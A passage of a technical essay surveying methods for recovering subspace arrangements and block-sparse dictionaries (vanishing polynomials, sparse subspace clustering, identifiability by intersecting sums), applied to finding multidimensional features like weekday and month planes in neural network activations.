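$$h(\ell) = \binom{\ell+2}{2} - a(\ell+1) - b + \binom{a}{2}.$$

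If we measure $h(3) = 4$ and $h(4) = 8$, the difference of 4 equals $5 - a$, so $a = 1$ and there is one plane. Substituting $a = 1$ gives two lines. Derksen proves that in $n$ dimensions, the values of $h$ at $n$ consecutive degrees, starting from $M$, determine the dimensions of all the subspaces. The argument also works if we start from any upper bound on $M$. *Estimation of Subspace Arrangements with Applications in Modeling and Segmenting Mixed Data* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2008) covers the Hilbert function as part of a wider treatment of fitting subspaces to mixed data.

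Without transversality, the dimensions of the subspaces and of their intersections no longer determine the count. Derksen compares two sets of three planes in four dimensions. In both sets, all three planes share one line, and any two meet only in that line. The planes in the first set together span the whole space, while those in the second span only three dimensions. The Hilbert functions of the two sets differ by one at every degree from 1 upwards. At degree 3 they are 10 and 11, and the formula would give 8. Three calendar features with a common "calendar" direction would be a case like this.

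The error here is only a constant, so the part of the formula that grows with the degree is still correct. *A complex associated to a family of ideals* (2026) proves more generally that the higher-degree terms remain correct under a weaker condition than Derksen's. Larger subspaces contribute terms of higher degree, so it may still be possible to count them when the small ones are in special position.

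### The number of monomials

In $n$ dimensions there are $\binom{M+n-1}{M}$ monomials of degree $M$. For 10 subspaces in 20 dimensions, this gives 20,030,010 monomials. Solving for their weights by a standard matrix factorisation takes on the order of $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per data point.

Projecting the data first avoids most of this computation when the subspaces have low dimension. Vidal and colleagues show that almost every projection to $d + 1$ dimensions keeps subspaces of dimension up to $d$ distinct and preserves their dimensions. We can therefore group the projected points and then fit a subspace to each group in the original space. If the 10 subspaces are planes, projecting from 20 dimensions to three reduces the number of monomials from 20,030,010 to 66.

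With 1,000 planes, the projected problem has 501,501 monomials, which is large but perhaps feasible. However, the projection crowds the planes together. Random planes in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but after projection to three dimensions a typical plane is only about 2 degrees from its nearest neighbour.

*Approximating Latent Manifolds in Neural Networks via Vanishing Ideals* (2025) tries to describe the internal representations of neural networks with vanishing polynomials. It reports that existing algorithms can't process such high-dimensional data, and that even on smaller problems they can produce millions of polynomials.

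### Noise

With noisy data, usually no polynomial of the required degree vanishes at every point, so one has to decide which polynomials come close enough. The number of polynomials kept determines the number of gradients and hence the dimensions of the subspaces. Vidal and colleagues choose this number with a criterion that penalises both the size of the errors and the number of polynomials. According to Tsakiris and Vidal, small mistakes in this number can dramatically change the grouping.

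The fit also minimises the wrong error. For hyperplanes (subspaces of dimension $n - 1$), it minimises the product of each point's squared distances to all the subspaces, rather than the squared distance to the nearest one, which is the natural error. The same displacement therefore counts for more at a point far from the other subspaces.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on two, three and four random planes in three dimensions, with 200 points per plane and up to 5% noise. Over 1,000 trials at each noise level, its error was about half that of an older method that factors the polynomial directly, but the error grew quickly with the number of planes. The best results came from using the algebraic answer as the starting point for a method that alternates between grouping points and fitting planes. This roughly halved that method's error compared with a random start, which suggests that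 the polynomials are more useful for finding a good starting point than for the final estimate.

To avoid choosing the number of polynomials, one can use only the best-fitting one and group points whose gradients are nearly parallel. This works for hyperplanes, which have a single perpendicular direction, but it can fail badly for smaller subspaces. Write the coordinates of the weekday, month and colour example as $(s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4)$. The polynomial

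$$s_1 s_4 - s_2 s_3$$

vanishes on all three planes. Its gradient at Monday, $(1,0,0,0)$, is $(0,0,0,1)$, while at $(0,1,0,0)$, a quarter turn away in the weekday plane, it is $(0,0,-1,0)$. The two gradients are perpendicular although the points share a plane. In fact this polynomial also vanishes on all of the 1,000 planes in four dimensions constructed earlier, so finding it gives no clue to how many planes there are.

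### Filtrated algebraic clustering

Tsakiris and Vidal's filtrated method uses one polynomial at a time but repeats the step until it has isolated the subspace of a chosen point:

1. Find a vanishing polynomial with a nonzero gradient at the point. The hyperplane perpendicular to this gradient contains the point's subspace.
2. Keep only the part of the union inside that hyperplane. Look for a polynomial that vanishes on this part but not on the whole hyperplane, and use its gradient to remove another dimension.
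3. Stop when there is no such polynomial. What remains is the subspace.

For Monday, the polynomial above removes the direction of $s_4$. The subspace $s_4 = 0$ contains the whole weekday plane, but only a line from each of the month and colour planes. The polynomial $s_2 s_3$ vanishes on the weekday plane and both lines, but its gradient at Monday is zero, so it gives no direction to remove. The cubic $s_1 s_3 (s_1 - s_3)$ also vanishes there, and its gradient at Monday points along $s_3$. Removing that direction leaves exactly the weekday plane.

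An earlier recursive method splits the data into a few large subspaces and then splits each of those. This can create what Tsakiris and Vidal call ghost subspaces. In the example of two lines and a plane, the first split gives the true plane and the plane that contains both lines. If the algorithm assigns data points on the intersection of these planes to the wrong plane, it reports the intersection as a third line. The filtrated method avoids this because it follows a single point through successively smaller subspaces. For noise-free points in general position on transversal subspaces, Tsakiris and Vidal prove that it finds the number of subspaces and a basis for each, given only an upper bound on their number.

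The version for noisy data replaces intersections with projections. It runs the procedure from every data point and records how much the projections shorten every other point. Points in the same subspace as the starting point should keep nearly all their length, and a standard clustering algorithm uses these lengths to form the groups. This version requires the number of subspaces but not their dimensions.

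Tsakiris and Vidal tested the filtrated method on three random subspaces of a nine-dimensional space, with 200 points in each. Without noise it made no errors, while grouping by the gradients of a single polynomial misplaced 39% of the points when the subspaces had dimensions 4, 5 and 6. They also compared it with sparse subspace clustering, which groups points by writing each one as a combination of the others. With noise of standard deviation 0.05 and subspaces of dimensions 2, 5 and 8, the filtrated method misplaced 3% of the points and sparse clustering misplaced 49%. When all three subspaces had dimension 3, the filtrated method misplaced 1% and sparse clustering 0%.

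So the filtrated method has an advantage on subspaces that nearly fill the space, whereas planes in a language model's activation space have far fewer dimensions than the space itself. The filtrated method can also do better on small subspaces. On 155 videos of two or three moving objects, where the subspaces have at most four dimensions, it misplaced 1.18% of the tracked points and sparse clustering misplaced 2.18%. But the filtrated method first had to reduce the data to at most eight dimensions, because it fits new polynomials at every step from every point.

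### Lifting to a lower degree

The degree has to reach $M$ because the method uses polynomials that vanish on every subspace. More recent work instead uses the span of the lifted points. *Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA* (Kileel and Pereira, 2019) estimates the subspaces by decomposing tensors, here arrays of averages of products of the data's coordinates.

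*Learning Arithmetic Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (2023) gives a related algorithm that tolerates noise. When lifted to degree $\ell$, each subspace spans a small space, which partial derivatives map into the corresponding space of degree $\ell - 1$. The algorithm takes the sum of these small spaces at each degree and looks for a way to split both sums into parts, so that every derivative maps each part of the first into the matching part of the second. Each matching pair gives one subspace. If the noise is small and the data are well conditioned, the recovered subspaces are close to the true ones. According to *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis* (2024), the main requirement is that the subspaces lifted to degree $\ell - 1$ are linearly independent.

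This can need a far lower degree than $M$. A plane lifted to degree 2 spans three dimensions, so 1,000 planes need 3,000 dimensions. There are 3,003 quadratic monomials in 77 variables, which is just enough. Degree 3, with 79,079 monomials, would then suffice for planes in general position. For activations that each contain a single feature, this looks much more promising than polynomials of degree 1,000.

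### Sums of several blocks

When each activation is a sum of vectors from $k$ blocks, the subspaces to recover are the sums of $k$ blocks. The identifiability theorem still applies if no such sum contains another, which holds whenever any $k + 1$ blocks are linearly independent. The weekday, month and colour planes fail this condition for $k = 2$ because any two of them span the whole four-dimensional space, so no nonzero polynomial vanishes on the data.

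When the condition holds, the obstacle is the degree, which must now be the number of possible sums. For planes, after projection to $2k + 1$ dimensions, the numbers are:

| Planes | Active at once | Possible sums | Monomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 66 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 211,876 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 4.9 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 501,501 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 499,500 | about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

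The data requirements grow in the same way. Ten planes with two active at once would require at least 211,875 noise-free activations, spread over all 45 pairs. Activations with only one active plane would help little, because each lies in nine of the sums and the gradient there is zero. If only a few combinations of features occur, the polynomial degree drops to the number of those combinations, but the method recovers only the sums that occur.

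The shortcuts also fail. In more than six dimensions, two sums of independent planes that share a plane are never transversal, so Derksen's formula gives the wrong counts. The lower-degree lift fails because the lifts of sums that share a block all contain the lift of that block, at every degree, and so can't be linearly independent. Even with a complete list of the sums, one would still have to intersect them to obtain the blocks.

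## Recovering subspaces by clustering data points

Another way to find unknown subspaces is to group the data points that share a subspace, then fit a subspace to each group. *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2012) does this by using the data points themselves as the dictionary, which avoids polynomials and their huge numbers of monomials. As before, each point lies in one of $M$ unknown subspaces.

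### Writing each point in terms of the others

The method has three steps:

1. For each point $y_i$, find the cheapest way to write it as a combination of the other points:
$$\min \sum_{j \neq i} |c_{ij}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i = \sum_{j\neq i} c_{ij}\,y_j .$$
2. Build a graph with one node per point, and link points $i$ and $j$ with weight $|c_{ij}| + |c_{ji}|$.
3. Cut the graph into groups. Ideally each subspace is one connected piece with no links to the others. In practice Elhamifar and Vidal use spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix of link weights and can tolerate a few weak wrong links.

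The weekday, month and colour planes in four dimensions give a small example. Space the seven days evenly around a circle in the weekday plane, the twelve months around a circle in the month plane, and seven colours around a circle in the colour plane, all scaled to length 1. The cheapest combination for Monday is

$$\text{Monday} = -0.555\ \text{Thursday} - 0.555\ \text{Friday},$$

at a cost of 1.11. Coefficients can be negative, so the days nearly opposite Monday are more useful than its neighbours (Tuesday and Sunday would cost 1.60). Repeating this for every day links the seven days in a single loop.

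Monday is also $\sqrt{2}$ times January minus the colour at the same angle. The absolute values of these coefficients sum to 2.41, and no other combination of months and colours that gives Monday has a smaller sum. This combination and the one above both use two points, so counting nonzero coefficients would give a tie, but the sum of absolute values is smaller for the weekdays.

A solution is subspace-preserving if every nonzero coefficient corresponds to a point from the same subspace as $y_i$. Most of the theory is about when the solution that minimizes the objective has this property.

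### From independent subspaces to an angle bound

The simplest sufficient condition is that the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of their sum. If a representation of $y_i$ uses points from other subspaces, their total contribution lies in both $y_i$'s own subspace and the sum of the others, so by independence it is zero. We can therefore delete these points, which makes the representation sparser. The arrangement of points within each subspace doesn't matter, as long as they still span it after any one of them is removed.

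But independence allows at most 2,048 planes in 4,096 dimensions, and it already fails for the three planes in the example. Disjoint subspaces only need to meet pairwise at the origin, and Elhamifar and Vidal give an exact condition for all links between their points to be correct. Take any nonzero vector that lies both in one subspace and in the sum of the others. The smallest sum of absolute coefficients needed to write it must be lower with points from its own subspace than with points from the others. In the example, this sum for a vector of length 1 in the weekday plane is at most 1.11 with weekdays (even after we remove one day) and at least 2.41 without them. In the month plane the figures are 1.04 and 1.41, so all the links are correct.

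The result also depends on how the points are spread within each plane. If the only months in the data are January, February and March, writing March as a combination of the other two requires coefficients whose absolute values sum to 2.73. For a combination of two weekdays and two colours, the sum is only about 1.45, so the method links March to both of the wrong planes, although the planes themselves are unchanged.

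To get a condition that uses angles, Elhamifar and Vidal bound the two costs separately. For points of length 1, the links from a subspace are correct if

$$\max_{Y}\ \sigma_{\min}(Y) > \sqrt{d}\,\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the smallest principal angle to any other subspace, $Y$ ranges over sets of $d$ independent points from the subspace, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. The left side is 1 if some $d$ points are perpendicular, and smaller otherwise. Planes must therefore be more than 45 degrees apart however well their points are spread, and four-dimensional subspaces more than 60 degrees. The month plane is exactly 45 degrees from the other two, so the bound fails in an example where the method works.

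The bound also fails on real data. In the 155 motion videos, the smallest principal angles are always below 10 degrees, yet the method misplaces only about 2% of the points. In simulations with three four-dimensional subspaces, each inside the sum of the other two, Elhamifar and Vidal found no errors once the angles and the number of points were large enough. But when the angles were small, adding points made the grouping worse because it also added wrong links.

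### Inradius and incoherence

*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2011) replaces the angle with a comparison that uses two quantities and depends on where the points lie.

The inradius measures how well the points are spread. For a point $x_i$ in subspace $\ell$, $P_{-i}$ is the smallest convex shape that contains all the other points of that subspace and their negatives. The inradius $r_i$ is the radius of the largest ball within the subspace that fits inside $P_{-i}$. For Monday, $r_i = \cos 25.7^\circ = 0.90$. If all the other points lay close to a single line, $r_i$ would be near zero, and a point far from that line would need very large coefficients.

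Subspace incoherence measures how close points from other subspaces come to certain directions in this one. For each $x_i$, let $\lambda_i$ be the shortest vector in the subspace that maximises $x_i^\top\lambda$ subject to $|x_j^\top \lambda| \leq 1$ for all the other points $x_j$ of the subspace. Its direction $v_i = \lambda_i/\|\lambda_i\|$ is called the dual direction. For Monday it is Monday's own direction. The incoherence is

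$$\mu_\ell = \max_{x \notin \text{subspace } \ell}\ \max_i\ |v_i^\top x| ,$$

where $x$ runs over the data points in the other subspaces. (Despite the name, a small value is good.)

The theorem states that the solutions are subspace-preserving if $\mu_\ell < \min_i r_i$ for every subspace. To see why, note that $\lambda_i$ has length at most $1/r_i$, so under this condition $|x^\top\lambda_i| < 1$ for every outside point $x$. For any representation of $x_i$,

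$$x_i^\top\lambda_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,x_j^\top\lambda_i \leq \sum_j |c_{ij}| ,$$

and the inequality is strict if any outside point has a nonzero coefficient. By linear programming duality, the left side equals the lowest cost achievable within the subspace. Using outside points therefore always costs more.

In the three-plane example, the incoherence is 0.71 for every plane and the inradius is at least 0.90, so the theorem covers this case. In general, the theorem covers every configuration that meets the angle bound, because $\mu_\ell \leq \cos\theta$ and $r_i \geq \sigma_{\min}/\sqrt{d}$.

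### Intersecting subspaces and random subspaces

The new condition compares particular directions with particular points, so it can hold even when two subspaces share a direction. Soltanolkotabi and Candés work this out for random points in fixed subspaces using the affinity, the square root of the sum of the squared cosines of all the principal angles. For subspaces of equal dimension it ranges from 0 to $\sqrt{d}$. If each subspace has $\rho d + 1$ points and there are $N$ points in total, the links are correct with high probability when

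$$\text{affinity} < \frac{c(\rho)}{t + 2\log N}\,\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log\rho}{32}} .$$

Here $c(\rho)$ can be taken as $1/\sqrt{8}$ once $\rho$ is large, and increasing $t$ raises the probability of success.

This surprising result doesn't help with planes. With $c = 1/\sqrt{8}$ and $t = 0$, two subspaces that share a single direction satisfy the inequality only if each has roughly 47,000 dimensions, even with the most favourable number of points. Many random points in a plane lie near a given line, but almost none do in a high-dimensional subspace. If the weekday and month planes shared one line and were otherwise perpendicular, some day would always lie within 13 degrees of that line and some month within 15 degrees. The incoherence would then be at least 0.94, above the weekday inradius of 0.90, so the deterministic condition would fail too.

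When the subspaces are also random, the condition becomes

$$d < \frac{c(\rho)^2\log\rho}{12\log N}\, n ,$$

and the probability of failure is at most $2/N + N e^{-\sqrt{\rho}\,d}$. The allowed dimension grows almost in proportion to $n$. The angle bound would allow only growth like $\sqrt{n}$, since random subspaces have $\cos\theta$ of about $\sqrt{d/n}$ up to a constant. In simulations with ten random subspaces in 50 dimensions, Soltanolkotabi and Candés found correct links for dimensions up to between 7 and 10, and they put the gap between their theory and such simulations at a factor of 8 to 10.

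The probability bound is again nearly useless for planes. The theorem caps $\rho$ at $e^{d/2}$, which is 2.7 for $d = 2$, so the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 with 25 or more points. I suspect random planes in thousands of dimensions are an easy case, since they are nearly perpendicular, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

### Correct links can leave a subspace in pieces

To identify the subspaces, the graph must connect all the points within each subspace, as well as avoid links between subspaces. The months example shows how this can fail. July is exactly opposite January, so the representation of January that minimizes the objective is minus July, with a value of 1. Every month is linked only to its opposite, and the twelve months split into six pairs. Each pair spans a line, so fitting a subspace to each pair gives six lines instead of one plane.

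In *Graph Connectivity In Sparse Subspace Clustering*, Nasihatkon and Hartley (2011) prove that the points in each subspace of dimension two or three form a connected graph if they are in general position. For a plane, this mainly means that no two points are parallel.

In a plane, we include the negatives of the points so that all coefficients can be positive. Each point then has one neighbour on its left and one on its right around the circle. Moving repeatedly to the left neighbour takes us all the way round, so the arcs between neighbours in one connected piece of the graph cover the whole circle. The arcs of a second piece would overlap these, and Nasihatkon and Hartley show that overlapping arcs imply a link, so the two pieces would be connected. In three dimensions, spherical triangles replace the arcs, and a single piece can leave holes, each covering less than half the sphere. Two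 separate pieces would each have to fit inside a hole of the other, which is impossible.

In four dimensions the result is false. Their counterexample puts points near two circles that don't meet:

$$(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \pm\delta,\ \pm\delta) \quad\text{and}\quad (\pm\delta,\ \pm\delta,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta),$$

with evenly spaced angles $\theta$. For suitable values of $\delta$ and enough angles, each point is linked to the next and previous points on its circle and to two points that differ from it in the sign of one $\delta$. All four neighbours belong to the same family, so the graph falls into two pieces. Small movements of the points don't change this, so it isn't a rare coincidence like the months. Similar constructions work in every higher dimension.

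But each of these two pieces still spans all four dimensions. Wang, Wang and Singh (2015), in *Graph Connectivity in Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, therefore compute the span of each connected piece and merge the pieces with the same span. They prove that correct links then identify every subspace and the membership of every point, provided that any $d$ points from the same subspace are linearly independent and no two subspaces are identical. Under the first condition, no point is a linear combination of fewer than $d$ others from its subspace, so every piece contains enough points to span its subspace. On data like the counterexample, with two overlapping four-dimensional subspaces, merging raised the accuracy from 73% to 99% without noise and from 77% to 93% with noise.

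Merging doesn't help with the months, because the six pairs span six different lines. Six lines and one plane both fit the data perfectly, so preferring the plane takes an extra assumption, for example that fewer subspaces are better.

Real activations won't be exactly opposite one another, but nearly opposite ones still cause a problem. If July is one degree to one side of the direction opposite January, and another month is 30 degrees to the other side, January's two coefficients have sizes 0.97 on July and 0.03 on the other month. The months in the plane are now connected, but only by very weak links. *Unbiased Sparse Subspace Clustering By Selective Pursuit* (2016) shows that gaps between bunches of points in a single plane can produce spurious clusters in this way.

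Elhamifar and Vidal suggest strengthening the connections with a second penalty that favours using the same few points in many representations. This penalty needs a small weight because, in their example of three lines in a plane, a large weight joins all three into one group.

For independent subspaces, a simpler way to avoid splitting is to take the link weights directly from the matrix $Y^\dagger Y$, where the columns of $Y$ are the data points and $Y^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. *LoomSC* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the resulting graph has no wrong links and exactly one connected piece per subspace. With weekdays and months alone, which are independent, this matrix links January to every other month except April and October, and the months stay connected.

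### Noise

With noisy data, step 1 allows some error in the fit:

$$\min_{c_i}\ \tfrac12\Bigl\|y_i - \sum_{j\neq i}c_{ij}y_j\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j \neq i}|c_{ij}| .$$

*Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2013) proves that a method of this kind can accurately recover the subspaces under mild requirements on their orientation and the number of samples. According to Wang and colleagues, the links can stay correct even when random noise is substantially larger than the signal.

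Their own guarantee for the complete grouping tolerates much less. Let $\sigma$ be the smallest singular value of any $d$ points from the same subspace, and let $r$ be the inradius. The noise on each point must have length below

$$\frac{r^2\sigma}{16(1+r)} ,$$

and the subspaces must be far enough apart compared with the noise. For the seven exact weekdays this allows noise of 0.8% of a point's length. More data makes the condition stricter, because some two points will be almost parallel. With 1,000 random points in a plane, the closest two directions are typically about three millionths of a radian apart, and the permitted noise falls below one ten-millionth.

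Wang and colleagues show that the dependence on $\sigma$ is unavoidable if an adversary can choose the noise. For example, noise of size $\epsilon$ can move the four points $(1,\epsilon)$, $(-1,\epsilon)$, $(\epsilon,1)$ and $(\epsilon,-1)$ onto the two axes, which splits the plane into two lines just as the months do. They conjecture that random noise is less harmful.

A different method chooses the $M$ subspaces that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest subspace. *A Concentration Inequality for the Covariance Matrix of an Arbitrary Subset* (2026) bounds the fraction of misplaced points at the optimal solution, and the bound falls polynomially as the signal-to-noise ratio rises. The bound requires each subspace to have at least on the order of $dM$ points and $d$ to be at least on the order of $\log N$, which excludes planes when the data set is large. The usual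 alternating algorithm also may not find the optimal solution.

### Missing entries

If we see every coordinate and the subspaces and points are in general position, $d+1$ points per subspace are enough to recover the subspaces, which means three points for each plane. In *The Information-Theoretic Requirements of Subspace Clustering with Missing Data*, Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak describe an exhaustive search that uses $d$ points to define a candidate subspace and checks whether another point lies in it. General position matters because Monday, January and the colour at the same angle also lie in one plane, which the search would accept.

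With missing coordinates, a false subspace can fit many points. In their example, one true line runs along $(1,1,1,1)$ and another along $(1,2,3,4)$. Suppose we observe these four incomplete points, the first three from the first line and the last from the second:

$$(1,1,\cdot,\cdot),\quad (\cdot,2,2,\cdot),\quad (3,\cdot,3,\cdot),\quad (1,\cdot,\cdot,4).$$

The single line along $(1,1,1,4)$ fits all the data points, although it is neither of the true lines. Trying every possible grouping of the points wouldn't reveal the mistake.

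Pimentel-Alarcón and Nowak prove that $(d+1)(n-d+1)$ incomplete points per subspace are enough with high probability, if the observed coordinates are random and each point has at least

$$\max\bigl\{12(\log(n/\varepsilon)+1),\ 2d\bigr\}$$

of them. The probability of failure is at most $M(d+1)\varepsilon$. For 1,000 planes in 4,096 dimensions, 12,285 points per plane with 264 observed coordinates each give a success probability of 99%. Earlier theory required vastly more data. For ten-dimensional subspaces in 100 dimensions, it asked for about a billion points per subspace, compared with 1,001 in the new count.

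They also give a test for the output of any clustering method. The test fits the subspaces on one part of the data and checks them on the rest. If a candidate subspace fits $n-d+1$ held-out points whose observed coordinates overlap in a suitable pattern, it is a true subspace with probability one.

These results show what the data determine, but practical algorithms usually need more data. *High Rank Matrix Completion via Grassmannian Proxy Fusion* (Li, Johnson and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2026) narrows this gap, but does not close it, with a method that does significantly better than leading alternatives when few entries are observed. *On deterministic conditions for subspace clustering under missing data* (Wang, Aeron and Aggarwal, 2016) also found, in simulations with missing entries, that accurate clustering did not always give accurate subspaces. Missing entries are less of a concern for neural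 networks, since researchers can record every coordinate of an activation.

### Several features active at once

All these theorems assume that each point lies in one of the subspaces to be recovered, which isn't true of an activation that contains both a weekday and a month. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) connects the theory to sparse autoencoders, but it also models an activation as a sum of several features.

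We could apply the theorems to the sums of $k$ blocks instead. The argument then breaks at its first step, which needs a representation of each point by others from its own subspace. For a typical activation, such a representation takes $kd$ other activations with exactly the same active blocks. If there are too few, the method has to use activations with different active blocks, for example

$$(\text{Tue}+\text{Mar}) = (\text{Tue}+\text{red}) + (\text{Fri}+\text{Mar}) - (\text{Fri}+\text{red}) .$$

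This links weekday-and-month activations to weekday-and-colour ones. With 1,000 planes and 20 active at once, there are about $3\times10^{41}$ possible active sets. Unless a few of these sets account for most activations, hardly any two activations will have the same active set, so correct links are impossible.

When combinations recur, as they might with $k = 2$, each sum may have enough data. But sums that share a block are neither independent nor disjoint, so the angle bound can't hold. Only the geometric condition could still apply, and even a successful clustering would return the sums instead of the blocks.

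## Learning the blocks when their grouping is unknown

Suppose each signal is a sum of vectors from up to $k$ blocks, and we know neither the atoms nor how they are grouped. Even a perfect method cannot determine the order of the blocks or, as before, the basis inside each one. It can recover at most the set of subspaces that the blocks span.

Silva, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces*, treat two solutions as equivalent if they differ only in these ways. For $k = 1$ they prove that the solution is unique in this sense with high probability, even if we see only part of each signal. Their proof tries every assignment of signals to blocks, which they admit is impractical.

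### Isolating a block by intersection

For larger $k$, the sums of blocks overlap. This overlap causes most clustering methods to fail, but it also makes it possible to recover the individual blocks.

Let $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ be independent subspaces, and suppose we have already found the sums $S_1 + S_2$ and $S_1 + S_3$. A vector that lies in both sums can be written in two ways,

$$a + b = a' + c,$$

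with $a$ and $a'$ in $S_1$, $b$ in $S_2$ and $c$ in $S_3$. Then $(a - a') + b - c = 0$, and independence forces $b = c = 0$. The vector is therefore $a$, which lies in $S_1$, so

$$(S_1 + S_2) \cap (S_1 + S_3) = S_1 .$$

For example, suppose that in six dimensions the weekday plane uses the first two coordinates, the month plane the middle two, and the colour plane the last two. The sum of the weekday and month planes is then every vector whose last two coordinates are zero, and the sum of the weekday and colour planes is every vector whose middle two are zero. These two sums intersect in the weekday plane. This doesn't work in the earlier four-dimensional example, because any two of the planes span the whole space, so the intersection is the whole space.

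We can compute the intersection using principal angles, since the number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection. With noise, no angle will be exactly zero, so we have to decide which ones are close enough. The result can also be sensitive to small errors. If some month direction and some colour direction are only 5 degrees apart, and both are perpendicular to the weekday plane, tilting one of the sums by a small angle can tilt the intersection by about 11 times as much.

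Independence isn't always necessary. Suppose that $v$ and $a$ span the weekday plane, $v$ and $b$ span the month plane, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ span the colour plane, with all five vectors independent. The intersections still isolate the weekday and month planes, even though both contain $v$. But both sums that contain the colour plane also contain $v$, so they intersect in the three-dimensional span of $v$, $c_1$ and $c_2$. If colours occur only with weekdays or months, a colour plane tilted towards $v$ fits the data just as well, because the other active plane contains $v$ and can make up the difference.

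### From single atoms to blocks

The theory of ordinary dictionaries uses the same idea. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which any sparse reconstruction of the data must recover the original atoms and coefficients, up to symmetries such as order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that the data needn't contain every combination of $k$ atoms. The main requirement is the singleton intersection property, which means that for each atom, the observed combinations containing it must share no other atom.

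A small number of combinations can be enough to satisfy this. If we arrange 1,000 atoms in a circle, observing the 1,000 neighbouring pairs is enough, out of 499,500 possible pairs. If we arrange 10,000 atoms in a square grid and activate one row or column at a time, 200 combinations of 100 atoms are enough.

Atoms that appear only in whole blocks violate the property. Every combination that contains the weekday atom $u_1$ also contains $u_2$, so intersecting these combinations leaves both atoms, and the data determine only the plane they span.

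*On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding* (Kong and Lucey, 2015) proves a version of the theorem for blocks. Suppose $D$ has a block restricted isometry constant below 1 for $2k$ blocks, which amounts to the null-space condition after rescaling. If another dictionary with the same number and size of blocks can represent every block $k$-sparse signal of $D$ with at most $k$ active blocks, then its blocks span the same subspaces as those of $D$. The proof first matches each sum of $k$ blocks in one dictionary to a sum in the other. It then intersects sums that differ in one block to get sums of $k-1$ blocks, and repeats this until only single blocks remain.

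This theorem assumes that all combinations of $k$ blocks occur. Neither Kong and Lucey nor Garfinkle and Hillar state a block theorem for data with only some combinations, but the argument for atoms carries over if the data are noise-free and all blocks have the same known dimension. Suppose that:

- Each observed combination has $k$ blocks, and each block occurs in exactly $r$ of them.
- The combinations that contain a given block have only that block in common.
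- The blocks in the union of any two observed combinations are independent.

Now take a rival dictionary that also has $M$ blocks of dimension $d$ and explains every signal with at most $k$ of them. It might explain different signals from one sum using different sets of blocks, but it has only $\binom{M}{k}$ sets to choose from. If we have more than

$$(kd-1)\binom{M}{k}$$

signals from that sum, and any $kd$ of them are independent, then some single set must explain at least $kd$ of them. These signals span the original sum, so the rival's sum must be the same subspace.

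The last step is to match the rival blocks to the original ones. No rival block can appear in more than $r$ of the matched sums, because any $r+1$ observed combinations have no block in common and their sums meet only at the origin. The matched sums contain $Mr$ blocks in total, counting repeats, so each of the $M$ rival blocks must appear exactly $r$ times. Each rival block therefore lies in the intersection of $r$ sums, and these must be exactly the sums that contain one particular original block. Their intersection is that original block, and since the dimensions agree, the rival block is the same subspace.

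This argument requires too many signals to be practical for large $k$. With 1,000 planes and 20 active at once, 1,000 combinations arranged in a circle would be enough, but the argument needs more than $10^{43}$ signals from each. This is a worst-case count. For ordinary atoms, Garfinkle and Hillar report that in small simulations, the probability of success quickly approaches one once the number of signals passes a small fraction of the theoretical requirement.

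Their theorem for atoms also allows for noise, with an error in the recovered atoms proportional to the noise level, and for a fitted dictionary with more atoms than the original. In the example of 1,000 atoms with neighbouring pairs, a fitted dictionary with 1,010 atoms must contain at least 990 of the original ones, up to the noise. The original dictionary may even fail the spark test, and so be unable to decode every sparse signal, as long as the combinations that make it fail don't occur in the data.

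### Blocks the data can't separate

If weekdays and months always occur together, intersections can isolate only the four-dimensional space that their two planes span, however many other features occur alongside them. Almost any two planes in that space explain the data equally well, so the eight continuous parameters that specify the pair are undetermined. A method that can learn four-dimensional blocks may report a single "date" feature, which would be consistent with the block-sparse model.

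The ambiguity is smaller when only one of the features depends on the other. Suppose a model represents hours in a plane that is active only when a weekday is also active ("Tuesday at noon"), while weekdays also occur without hours. Intersections can isolate the weekday plane, but for hours they give only the sum of the weekday and hour planes. If $P$ and $C$ are the matrices for weekdays and hours, then for any $d \times d$ matrix $\Lambda$,

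$$P\,p + C\,c = P\,(p + \Lambda c) + (C - P\Lambda)\,c .$$

We can therefore move part of the hour's contribution into the weekday plane without changing any signal. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives this identity for single directions, where $\Lambda$ is a number, and points out that each feature stays active in the same signals. The same holds for blocks, apart from rare cancellations, and the coordinates $c$ don't change either. So we can tell from the data when an hour is present and which hour it is, but not which plane represents hours.

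The shape of the feature may also be ambiguous. If the hours lie on a circle in a plane perpendicular to the weekday plane, one choice of $\Lambda$ turns the circle into an ellipse that is 1.41 times as long as it is wide. Requiring the two planes to be perpendicular would select the circle, but the data don't establish this extra assumption. Statistical independence could also select the circle, because if the weekday and the hour vary independently, any nonzero $\Lambda$ makes their coordinates correlated.

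### The wrong block size

The uniqueness theorems for $k > 1$ assume we know $d$. If the fitted blocks are too small, a plane splits into two directions that are almost always active together, and these can be any two non-parallel directions in the plane.

Blocks that are too large can join unrelated features. Suppose the data come from four planes for weekdays, months, colours and animals, with any two active at once, and we fit two blocks of dimension four. The planes can be paired in three ways, and each pairing reconstructs every signal with at most two active blocks. We can choose the pairing with the fewest active blocks on average, since two joined planes need only one block when both are active. This would favour joining weekdays with months if they often occur together, but frequent co-occurrence does not show that they form one irreducible feature.

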